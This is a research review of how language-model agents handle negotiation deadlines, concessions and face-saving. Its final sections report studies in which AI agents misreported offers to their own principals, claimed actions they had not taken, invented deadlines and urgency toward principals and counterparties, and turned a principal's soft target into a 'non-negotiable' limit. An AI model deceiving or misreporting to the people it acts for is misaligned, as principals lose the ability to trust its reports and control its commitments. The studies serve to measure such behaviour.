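Timestamps help models judge elapsed time only a little. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether 18 models could tell when to look something up again and when to rely on an earlier answer. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none got past 65% with them. Models looked things up more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may have been using the number of turns to estimate how much time had passed.

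### A job offer in five minutes

Sehgal and colleagues tested awareness of time in a negotiation between a hiring manager and a job candidate, with the same model playing both. The two must agree on seven terms, including salary, vacation and starting date, and each has a private table showing how many points every option is worth. They want opposite things on salary, but they can trade concessions on other terms. With an early start, the manager gains up to 4,000 points and the candidate loses at most 1,200. Vacation is the reverse, with 4,000 points at stake for the candidate and 1,200 for the manager. Either side can also leave for an outside option worth 4,500 points.

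The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds for each negotiation. To imitate speech, the software deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words a minute, so a typical message of 93 words took 37 seconds. The agents' instructions explained this rule. Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations at each time limit in each condition, starting with the version of GPT-5.1 that then powered ChatGPT.

When the instructions gave the total time limit once, at the start, the agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, or 4%. When every incoming message also showed the seconds left, they reached a deal in 97 of 300, or 32%. The countdown raised the deal rate most in percentage points under the longest limit, from 11% to 56%.

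The countdown hardly changed what the agents offered. They used about 630 words per negotiation in both conditions, and neither their first offers nor their last offers differed much in value between conditions. But the odds that an agent accepted an offer were more than six times as high with the countdown, after controlling for the time limit and the offer's value to the agent receiving it. The last offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, more than twice the 9,000 from their outside options, so most of the failed negotiations probably left the two sides with less in total than a deal would have.

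Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the clock limit with a turn limit of between five and nine messages. At least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal under every turn limit, and in all five failures one agent deliberately took its outside option. The timed negotiations averaged about seven messages, so agents on the clock usually had enough turns to settle. This rules out the explanation that the model can't strike a deal in a short exchange. Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact, because a long message takes more time than a short one but still counts as one turn.

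### Forgetting the deadline or failing to act on it

One possible explanation is that the agents needed to know the exact time left. To test this, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. This produced even more deals than the countdown, although it gave no information about the time. The model can therefore respond to a deadline, and the lack of an exact countdown isn't always why it fails to. But the reminder was the same in the first minute as in the last, so an agent could follow this instruction to hurry without any sense of time.

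The agents may also have lost track of a limit they had seen only once. In one further test, the software repeated the total time limit at every turn without showing how much was left. In another, the instructions told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Extra help | Limit given once | With the extra help | With a countdown |
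|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Total limit repeated | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 (chat version) | Total limit repeated | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | Total limit repeated | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Told to track time | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 (chat version) | Told to track time | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to track time | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Repeating the total time helped two of the models a little and the third not at all, so forgetting the limit can explain only a small part of the failure. The instruction to track time had more varied effects, and it helped the chat version of GPT-5.1 more than the countdown did. That model already had the rule for speaking time and the full transcript, so it could have estimated the time fairly well, but apparently it didn't until told to.

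The same instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini, and it clearly hurt its results when Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay. GPT-5-mini then reached a deal at least 95% of the time without the instruction, but only 21% to 60% of the time with it. Perhaps the calculations took too long or came out wrong. No single explanation fits all three models, and a firm can't assume that what helps one agent meet a deadline will work for another.

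The baselines also changed between experiments. With the countdown, the chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal 32% of the time in the original experiment and 23% or 24% in the later ones. OpenAI could change that version without notice, so Sehgal and colleagues compared each test only with baselines from the same period.

### Long messages and long thoughts

The main experiment covered ten combinations of model and reasoning setting. Reasoning models write private reasoning before they answer, and it is often much longer than the answer. The first three columns of figures below are averages from negotiations in which the agents saw the limit only once.

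| Model | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message | Deals, limit given once | Deals, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 106 | 0 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 7.7 | 48 | 0 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.8 | 99 | 1,498 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (chat version) | 6.7 | 93 | 65 | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 141 | 1,792 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
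| GPT-5.1 (standard version) | 2.7 | 216 | 61 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9 | 208 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 3.3 | 153 | 615 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 3.2 | 142 | 785 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 1.9 | 49 | 2,555 | 0% | 3.0% |

The countdown helped in nine of the ten rows, though only slightly in some, and five of the differences are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Six rows are close to zero in both conditions. They provide little evidence about temporal awareness, because an agent that can hardly ever finish in time benefits little from knowing the time.

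Claude's long messages may be a simpler explanation for its trouble than weak bargaining, which Sehgal and colleagues suspect was the main problem. Without reasoning, its average message took 83 seconds to "speak", so only three or four would fit into five minutes. The standard version of GPT-5.1 was just as wordy. Both models were told that longer messages took more time, so failing to be brief was itself a failure to adapt to the deadline. Qwen without reasoning wrote the shortest messages and did fairly well with or without a countdown, but its last offers were worth at most about 9,100 points to the two sides combined, around half as much as most of the other models' offers.

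Reasoning uses up time just as speaking does, but the other side hears nothing. With reasoning on, a Qwen negotiation contained about 94 words of conversation, or 37 seconds of speech, under time limits that averaged 300 seconds. Much of the remaining time went to reasoning. GPT-5 spoke for about 140 seconds per negotiation, in only two or three messages.

A slow agent has fewer chances to make and answer offers, and it may also lose the chance to make the final offer. Suppose the deadline is 5:00, the buyer's agent needs a minute to think, and the seller's needs two seconds. If the seller's agent demands $99 at 4:58:59, the buyer's agent can't reply until 4:59:59. It can still accept, but the seller's agent wouldn't have time to answer a counteroffer.

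In theory, an agent's slowness could also help it. If the buyer's agent offers $61 at 4:59:30, it won't have time to consider a counteroffer, so the seller's agent has to accept or lose the sale. This resembles Schelling's messenger, who can't be reached when the other side wants to haggle. But the tactic requires precise timing, and both cases are deductions from the ultimatum argument, not experimental findings.

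An agent may answer too late on the offers that need the most thought. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample automatically, much as a late answer to a final offer means no deal. When the model had 2.1 seconds to answer, its late answers would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived in time, because it thought longest about cases where thinking improved its decision.

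They also found that a busy server makes lateness much more common. When they raised the number of simultaneous requests to a small model on one chip from 8 to 56, the share of its reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1%. If many agents shared a server and all waited until just before the same deadline, they could make one another late.

### When the failure matters

The simulated speech makes the deadline much tighter than it would be for two agents exchanging text at full speed. Sehgal and colleagues also tested the chat version of GPT-5.1 without simulated speech. When the agents had 30 seconds, showing them a countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 1% to 84%. With 60 seconds, the share rose from 83% to 96%, and with two minutes or more, nearly every negotiation ended in a deal with or without the countdown. Two fast agents that start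 at noon are therefore unlikely to miss a 5 pm deadline through poor timekeeping alone. The risk is greater when agents negotiate by phone, when a human takes an hour to reply, or when talks start just before the deadline.

In a second scenario, about hiring an animator, no pair reached a deal without the countdown. With the countdown, 3% to 5% of pairs reached one when the limit was six to eight minutes. Deals were again more common with the countdown, but with so few of them, this is weak evidence that the result holds for other negotiations.

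The experiment also has no human comparison. The students at Bilkent agreed more than two thirds of the time with only 90 seconds, but they were dividing one sum instead of settling seven terms. People wouldn't necessarily do better than the agents at the hiring task. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people and models timed tasks on simulated websites, including a live auction. People succeeded in 7% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 52%, although people did much better in fast games.

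Sehgal and colleagues used the same model on both sides and always gave the countdown to both agents, so their results can't show which side would gain if only one could see the time. A seller's agent with the countdown might hold out while a buyer's agent without it fails to notice the deadline, or both might lose the deal.

### Newer models, with clocks

All the models in the hiring negotiation date from 2025. Newer models have done well at keeping to time limits when working alone. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. GPT-6 Astra used 95% of the time on average, Claude Fable 5.2 used 86% and Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%. Across all models, agents submitted their work before time ran out in 91% of attempts. When Cole and colleagues cut the limits, in some runs to a few minutes, the Claude models still stopped at about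 the same fraction of the time allowed.

Agents can stay within a time limit more easily than they can work for a set amount of time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents with access to a clock to work on tasks for a stated period. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested.

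These agents seem to work out how much time has passed from timestamps and other clues rather than sense it directly. When asked how long a finished task had taken, Sol was typically off by 7% if its records still contained these clues. Without them, Sol was typically off by a factor of more than five, and Astra and Fable by a factor of about 2.6.

AI agents also still do worse when time passes while they think. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks when the clock stopped while it reasoned and 14% when the clock kept running. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 42% to 58% with the clock stopped, but cut it from 16% to 8% with the clock running. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the newer GPT-6.1 Sol beat a fast decision model in five of six types of game when the game paused for it, but fell far behind in live play.

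A negotiating agent built on one of the newest models would probably miss fewer deadlines than GPT-5.1 did, if it could check a clock and kept its reasoning short. But the engineering and duration tests had no opponent, so they can't show whether an agent expects the other side to concede as time runs out.

### What to tell the agent

Agents that can check the time may still fail to act on it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users returned to a conversation weeks after a booked appointment and asked how to plan their evening. The agents reliably checked the date, and some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, yet many still told the user to prepare for it. The error disappeared when the software stated outright that the date had passed. By analogy, it might work better for the seller's software to write "two minutes left, then no sale"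 than "4:58 pm".

The urgency line worked very well for Sehgal and colleagues, but it is a riskier choice when only one agent receives it. Both of their agents received it, so neither gained an advantage. If only the seller's agent sees the line from the first message, it may make concessions hours before it needs to.

Another option is to train agents to handle time limits. Cheng and colleagues found that a general reminder to watch the elapsed time did almost nothing, while training small open models on examples of good decisions improved them greatly. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) reports that agents trained under a running clock handled time pressure better than those trained without one. The first result comes from tasks that involve looking things up and the second from simulated environments, so the gains may not carry over to bargaining.

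The choice of clock also affects what researchers can conclude about the deadline effect. If the seller's agent refuses $80 at 4:58 and the machine goes unsold, the refusal looks like brinkmanship, but the agent may not have known how late it was. Repeating the negotiation with the remaining time in every message would help show which explanation is right. A clock can also let an agent wait deliberately. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that in 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have finished its task and then paused itself to fill the remaining time. An agent that can do this could also leave an offer unanswered until 4:59.

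## When AI agents concede and settle

An AI agent with a 5 pm deadline may settle at noon, even if it can track exactly how much time is left and could leave the offer unanswered until 4:59. In older negotiating programs, the programmer wrote a formula that set in advance when the program would settle.

### Lateness written into the code

*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes agents that negotiate inside a company. In its example, British Telecom's sales, design and legal departments each have an agent, and the agents bargain over the price, quality and timing of the work they do for one another. Each agent combines simple rules called tactics. One tactic may imitate the other side's concessions, while another depends only on the time left. An agent can give the time-based tactic more weight as its deadline approaches.

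Under the time-dependent tactic, an agent starts at its best price and moves towards its worst. By time *t* of a total *T*, it has conceded this fraction of the range:

(*t*/*T*)^(1/*b*)

The programmer chooses *b*. An agent with a *b* above 1 concedes early, and one with a *b* below 1 concedes late. With a *b* of 0.2, the exponent is 5, so the agent has conceded 3% when half the time has passed and 59% when nine-tenths has passed.

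In the machine example, the seller's agent would come down from $100 towards $60 while the buyer's agent went up from $60 towards $100. If both use the same *b*, they meet at $80, when each has conceded half its range. That happens when 0.5^*b* of the available time has passed, which is 87% for a *b* of 0.2. The table gives the times for talks that run from 9 am to 5 pm.

| *b* | Conceded at half time | Conceded at nine-tenths | Agents meet at |
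|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 98% | 9:15 am |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 1:00 pm |
| 0.2 | 3% | 59% | 3:58 pm |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0.5% | 4:53 pm |

If the buyer's agent has a *b* of 5 and the seller's has 0.2, they settle just before 2 pm at about $96. Each principal therefore gains by choosing a lower *b* than the other, and if both keep lowering it, their agents settle later and later. In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, two very patient agents still settle immediately.

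An agent also needs a rule for accepting offers. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, compared such rules in three-minute negotiations between programs from a 2010 competition. The most common rule was to accept an offer at least as good as the one the agent was about to make. Two agents that concede little may never reach that point, so Baarslag and colleagues added a second way to accept near the deadline. With ten minutes left, for example, the agent accepts the current offer if it is at least as good as the best one from the previous ten minutes, on the assumption that nothing better will come in the time remaining. Rules of this kind did better than most of the simpler ones.

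When programs like these settle late, the reason is in their code. A language model has no explicit formula for when to settle, so researchers have to infer its habits from the offers it makes.

### The shape of a concession

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models haggled over a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times, and the human results came from an earlier experiment by Heddaya and colleagues.

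For each side of each negotiation, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the offers:

offer at turn *x* = *m* + *s* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In the formula, *m* is the midpoint of a side's offers, *s* is half the total distance the side moves, *a* is how abruptly it moves, and *c*/*a* is the turn at which it moves fastest.

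Two measures come from this curve. Burstiness is *a* × *s*, with both numbers first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so it is high when a negotiator makes a large concession within a few turns. Rigidity is 1 − 1.32/(*an*), where *n* is the number of turns. It estimates the share of the negotiation that falls outside the stretch of fastest movement. Over six turns, an *a* of 1 gives a rigidity of 0.78 and an *a* of 0.3 gives 0.27. These are the medians from negotiations in ordinary language, with average numbers of turns:

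| Negotiators | Buyer's burstiness | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's burstiness | Seller's rigidity | Turns | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 5.6 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 5.0 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 6.2 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 5.3 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 5.8 | $226,300 |

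The AI sellers conceded in much the same pattern as human sellers, but the AI buyers scored far lower than human buyers on both measures. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers made offers centred on $225,000, and the median deal closed at $225,000, so the sellers did nearly all the conceding. These prices are evidence against Shah and colleagues' interpretation of that model's low scores as a tendency to yield too soon. A buyer who hardly changes its offer has an almost flat curve with no burst, which the formula can score as perfect flexibility.

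The measures have other problems. The curve has four adjustable numbers, but each negotiation has at most about six offers, so many different curves would fit. Shah and colleagues also describe rigidity in one place as the share of turns without a concession, which is a different quantity. A burst can come at any point, so the turn of fastest movement, *c*/*a*, would be the most useful number for studying deadlines, but they don't report it in their tables. The prompts they print also don't include a turn limit.

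People split the $10,000 surplus evenly, while sellers run by GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically got none of it. Sellers run by some models revealed their reservation value early, despite instructions not to. The prompts may also have contributed, because the buyer's instructions printed for a later part of the study give $225,000 as the target price.

In that later part, Shah and colleagues varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. For example, one seller was in no hurry and had other interested buyers, while another wanted to sell at almost any price during a recession. When the prompts included details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in five of the six, including one with a desperate seller and one with a desperate buyer. Each model apparently defaulted to one price, however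 urgently either side needed a deal.

Liang and Xu tested nine models of very different strength and found that the strongest captured more of the possible surplus. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which isn't enough to establish that.

### More willing to agree than people

Several experiments have found that language models are more willing to settle than people. According to Liang and Xu's summary, *Talking Terms* (Kirshner and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more inclined towards agreement than people when bargaining over supply contracts. This increased the total gain but could make the split less equal.

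In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while the other colours had private values between 10 cents and a dollar. Players alternated in proposing swaps over nine turns, and either of the other two could accept each proposal. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played games with the same starting chips and values, as did a program built to maximize its expected gain from each trade.

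People mostly proposed swapping similar numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other players seldom refused. The specialized program asked for more chips than it offered and was refused most often, but it still produced the largest total gains, reaching 74% of the theoretical maximum in the simplest version of the game. GPT-4o did about as well as people overall, and Gemini did worse.

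Players can reach the same total while making different mistakes. Qian and colleagues checked whether players made trades that used up chips they would have needed for a better offer later. Such trades are the game's closest equivalent to settling too early. The language models made them slightly more often than the other players did. Qian and colleagues suggest that models concede because their training rewards smooth, cooperative conversation and gives them little feedback on what they lose by conceding. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

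Agents that are willing to concede don't always reach a deal. In the hiring negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues ran, most pairs with a time limit failed to agree. Both models compared with people date from 2024, so the comparison shows how an earlier generation behaved with little prompting.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who holds out needs some idea of what the other side will give up. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use this knowledge. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and trade-in value. In some negotiations, one or both agents learned from the prompt what mattered most to the other.

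By the middle of the talks, buyers who had this information scored above 0.7 out of 1 for correctly naming, in their private reasoning, the seller's main priorities. Agents without the information also did better than chance.

Knowing the other side's priorities didn't reliably help the party that knew them. Cosentino and colleagues scored each party's outcome from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. A repeat with another model, DeepSeek-R1, produced almost exactly the same gain for the buyer.

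The reasoning and the offers show that sellers who knew a buyer wanted, say, a luxury interior tended to make the mistake of offering it without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer gave way.

In 123 deals for sedans, the first price proposed was closely related to the final price, while the weight each side placed on price made little difference. The prompts described those weights only in rough categories such as "critical" and "flexible", which may have weakened their relationship to the final price. Opening offers influence human negotiators too.

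Cosentino and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by making agents write down a concession and a demand before each offer. This did not clearly improve efficiency, and impasses among informed Qwen agents rose from 13% to 20%, though that difference could be due to chance. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a concession on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller answered by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's took away what the buyer had wanted in return for the concession.

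If an agent's final price depends largely on the opening price, ten more turns of negotiation won't earn the seller much. She would probably gain more by giving the agent a high opening price than by telling it to be patient.

### On which turn do deals close?

Researchers would need to count agreements turn by turn, under a limit that both agents know, to find out whether language models bunch their deals at the end. No such count seems to have been published. Sehgal and colleagues report that nearly all pairs agreed under limits of five to nine turns, but this agreement rate doesn't show on which turn they agreed.

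Liang and Xu come closest. Their agents knew that they had ten rounds, with one offer in each. When the prompt contained no discount factor, so that delay did not reduce a deal's value, deals took 4.02 rounds on average, and agents accepted the first offer in 4.3% of negotiations. These two numbers imply that at most 26% of the deals closed in round ten. If a share *z* closed in round ten and the rest closed as early as possible (about 4% in round one and the others in round two), the average would be about 1.96 + 8*z*, which reaches 4.02 when *z* is about 26%.

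The true share is probably much smaller, because many deals must have closed in rounds three to nine. At Bilkent, 41% of the agreements under the ten-minute limit came in the last tenth of the time. The comparison is rough, since a round isn't a minute and the two tasks differed, but it suggests that these agents bunched their deals at the deadline less than the students did. Some models may be exceptions, such as Gemini 3 Flash, whose average of 5.28 rounds means that up to 41% of its deals could have closed in round ten.

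The agent that moved second also had a reason to wait, because it would make the last of the ten alternating offers. By the ultimatum argument, it could refuse everything until then and demand nearly the whole surplus. Negotiations lasted four rounds on average, so either agents seldom did this or their opponents conceded enough to make them settle earlier.

Other experiments can't resolve the question because they script the timing. In the car negotiations, the prompts told agents to converge from turn 16 and announced a final round at turn 31. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests language models against a simulated opponent with a built-in deadline clock. The pressure rises with the square root of the share of rounds used, reaching half its maximum after a quarter of the rounds, and is deliberately spread out in this way. Late deals in either experiment might come from the instructions or the simulation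 rather than from a habit of the model.

A proper test would vary the limit and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Some pairs would know that they had exactly six turns, others that they had twelve, and others that there was no limit. Waiting would cost nothing, as in Roth's lottery games, and nobody would tell the agents to converge. For each turn *k*, the researchers would calculate

chance of agreement = deals made on turn *k* / pairs still bargaining when turn *k* begins.

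Dividing last-turn agreements by all pairs, rather than by the pairs still bargaining, can hide a deadline effect. Suppose that 90 of 100 pairs settle before turn twelve, the last turn, and eight of the other ten settle on it. Only 8% of all pairs settle on the last turn, but 80% of those that reach it do.

Comparing the limits then shows the deadline's effect. If pairs have a 70% chance of agreeing on turn six when it is their last, and a 15% chance when they have six more, the limit is responsible. If the chance is about 15% either way, agents are settling at their own pace. Another group, cut off after six turns without warning, would confirm that the effect comes from knowing the limit. Telling only one agent about the limit would show which side benefits from knowing it.

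The main practical difficulty is that few pairs may last until the end. Distinguishing a 15% chance from a 30% chance takes roughly 120 pairs that reach the end under each limit. If only a tenth of pairs do, the experiment needs about 1,200 negotiations per limit, which is expensive with students but small compared with the 9,840 that Liang and Xu ran. Researchers could then repeat the test with a clock limit, stating the remaining time in every message.

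### Time saved or money given away

Settling early is sometimes the right decision. Suppose the buyer offers $75 for the machine at 9:05, and the seller's agent thinks the buyer would pay $85 at 4:55. The seller gains $15 by accepting now. By waiting, the seller gains $25 if the buyer agrees to $85 and nothing if there is no deal, so waiting is worth it only if the chance of agreement is above 60%. The students with ten minutes at Bilkent agreed more than 95% of the time, so people like them could reasonably wait. An agent that loses track of time, as the hiring agents did, should take the $75.

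Settling early may save little time when both negotiators are AI agents, since ten more rounds may take only a minute. The time saved matters more when each reply has to come from a busy person, or when the buyer's workshop is idle until the deal is made.

Some agents settle in fewer rounds without giving anything up. Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 negotiate against itself with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning cut the average negotiation from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, with no detectable change in the total gain or how it was divided. But both sides got the extra reasoning, so the result doesn't show what happens when only one agent is in a hurry.

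When GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini sold to each other, GPT-5.2 held out longer and made an average profit of $931, compared with GPT-5-mini's $680. Holding out may explain some of the $251 difference, but GPT-5.2 may simply have made better offers. A model that bargains slowly isn't necessarily a tough negotiator. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took more rounds than any other model when bargaining with itself, but it was the weakest seller against other companies' flagship models.

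The house sales are the clearest case of agents giving money away. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents finished about half a turn sooner than people, and the typical seller got $5,000 less. That money went to the buyer, so nothing was lost overall, but the person selling was worse off and might even suspect her agent of colluding with the buyer's. The agent's readiness to settle would be enough to explain the result.

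A cautious principal could let the language model write the messages and leave acceptance to a rule like Baarslag's, which rejects an early offer if the agent's next proposal would be better for her. This would protect her from an agent that gives in too soon, as long as its proposals stay firm. But it would also bring back late deals, and the last acceptable offer might arrive after the deadline.

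## Whether AI agents hold out to save face

An AI agent costs its principal money when it settles too early or refuses a profitable final offer. A person may refuse such an offer to save face. A language model can also refuse by writing "I won't go below $85", but those words alone don't show why it refused.

### Three claims about face

The claim that AI agents save face can mean three things. None requires a model to feel shame, and each needs its own evidence.

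The simplest explanation for why an AI agent might hold out to save face is that models imitate people. They learned from text in which people defend their positions, soften refusals and cover up mistakes. Polite wording shows that a model imitates how people talk, but not that it would also refuse a deal to save face. To test that, researchers could have a seller's agent announce "not below $85" to an audience in half of the negotiations and say nothing in the other half. The seller's reservation value would be $60 in every negotiation, and no later sales would be at stake. If the agent turned down a final offer of $80 more often after the announcement, it would be acting like a person saving face.

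An agent might also try to save face for its principal. For example, it might accept $3 less for the machine in exchange for wording that lets the seller say she kept her promise. If it did this more often when the other side knew who she was, that would be evidence that it was protecting her image.

The third claim is that a principal may be able to concede through an agent without the embarrassment of conceding in person. Evidence for this would be a seller who accepts $80 through an agent but refuses it face to face, or onlookers who see her as less weak when an agent made the concession.

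Many refusals by AI agents have a more ordinary explanation than saving face. In one negotiation from *TERMS-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini was selling an item for which it could accept as little as 30.9, and the buyer would have paid up to 51.6. It opened at 90, refused to move and rejected the buyer's counteroffer with "I cannot accept a price below my minimum threshold." Both sides lost a worthwhile deal. The agent seems to have treated bargaining as a matter of accepting or rejecting each offer. Nothing in the exchange suggests that an audience or an earlier promise mattered.

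### Polite refusals in English and Korean

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) came closer to measuring face. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over 12 Craigslist listings, in English or in Korean translation. Some buyers had prompts to be cooperative, others had prompts to be headstrong, and the rest had no persona. Some sellers needed cash quickly. A second model then labeled each message for face-threatening acts, such as rejecting an offer.

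Roughly nine in ten messages contained such an act in both languages. Sellers softened 3.6% of theirs in English and 11.7% in Korean, while buyers softened 45% and 52%. So the model reproduces face-saving language, and the amount varies with the language of the conversation. However, the labels had only informal spot checks, and the experiment tested translated prompts, so it doesn't show how Korean people bargain.

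Negotiations in Korean also ended in a deal more often, 77.3% of the time compared with 52.5% in English.

| Buyer's persona | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

When an English-speaking buyer with no persona faced a seller in no hurry, only 4 of 36 negotiations ended in a deal. In 28 of the 32 failures, the buyer treated its target price as a hard limit and walked away. The buyer's target was below the seller's, so two agents that both did this could never agree. Because this is a simpler explanation for the failures in English, and because the sellers also conceded far more in Korean, the results don't show that softer refusals made it easier to give way.

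The headstrong buyers' results support this reading. In English, these buyers reached more deals than buyers with no persona, perhaps because their prompt told them to concede when they would otherwise lose the deal, which made it clear that the target was not a limit.

When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, the difference between languages was smaller (48.6% against 34.7%). They didn't label the messages for politeness. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, found that a change of language can also make agents refuse more. In ultimatum games between older models, responders accepted 93.1% of the time in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. Opening offers in Gujarati were as generous as in English, so they don't explain the extra refusals there. But Sinha and colleagues didn't measure face, and the models may have been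 less competent in Gujarati.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) applies face theory to chatbots that refuse users' requests. The models often told users that a request was unacceptable but rarely apologized or showed empathy. The paper interprets this as models protecting their own image as moral authorities at the expense of the user's image. Safety training could produce the same wording, since developers teach models which requests to refuse and how, so wording alone is weak evidence that a model is trying to save face. None of these experiments tested whether a model would pass up a favorable deal to avoid looking weak.

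### When the principal stays in the conversation

Human representatives often bargain harder when they answer to constituents. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues tested whether an AI agent also changes when its principal is present. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including selling a bicycle, splitting $100 and dividing camping supplies. Each model played each game 100 times with a principal present on one side and 100 times with no principal present.

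Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the principal. When the principal was absent, the agent's prompt described what the principal wanted. When present, the principal briefed the agent privately, answered its questions during the talks and had to approve the final deal, but couldn't see the messages between the two agents. The other side's agent always worked alone.

Parties with a principal present earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 36% in a simple sale and 26% in splitting $100, but there was no clear gain in the two games about dividing several kinds of item. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, at 19.0%, while Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 1.7% could be due to chance.

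The agents also bargained more firmly. Their opening offers were 0.30 standard deviations more aggressive on average, though this varied greatly between games, and in one game they were less aggressive. The agents made 5.0 offers instead of 2.9 and conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games.

Agents also turned preferences into fixed limits in 2.9% of negotiations without a principal and 17.4% of those with one. One principal called its figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but its agent told the other side the figure was "non-negotiable".

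This habit can make the principal lose face. Suppose the seller of the machine hopes for $85 but would take less, and her agent announces that $85 is final. If the agent later accepts $80, she looks like someone who bluffs. If it refuses, she may lose a $20 gain to defend a promise she never made. Pan and colleagues found almost no relationship between this habit and payouts, so she can't count on the bluff to earn her more.

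### False reports and invented deadlines

Agents misled their own principals in 14.3% of negotiations with a principal present, mostly by misreporting the offers or the state of the talks. They claimed to have done something they hadn't in 3.3% of negotiations and invented urgency in 2.5%. One agent told its principal that it would close the deal unless it heard otherwise within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

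Agents also behaved worse towards the other side. The share that made false statements, invented urgency or offered terms outside the negotiation rose from 2.6% without a principal to 5.5% with one. Invented urgency alone rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. In one case the agent warned that small concessions would leave both sides with nothing, while noting in its private reasoning that 30 turns remained.

Results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its principal in half of its negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average falls from 14.3% to about 9%. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified all these cases, and its judgments agreed fairly well with one researcher's labels for 20 negotiations.

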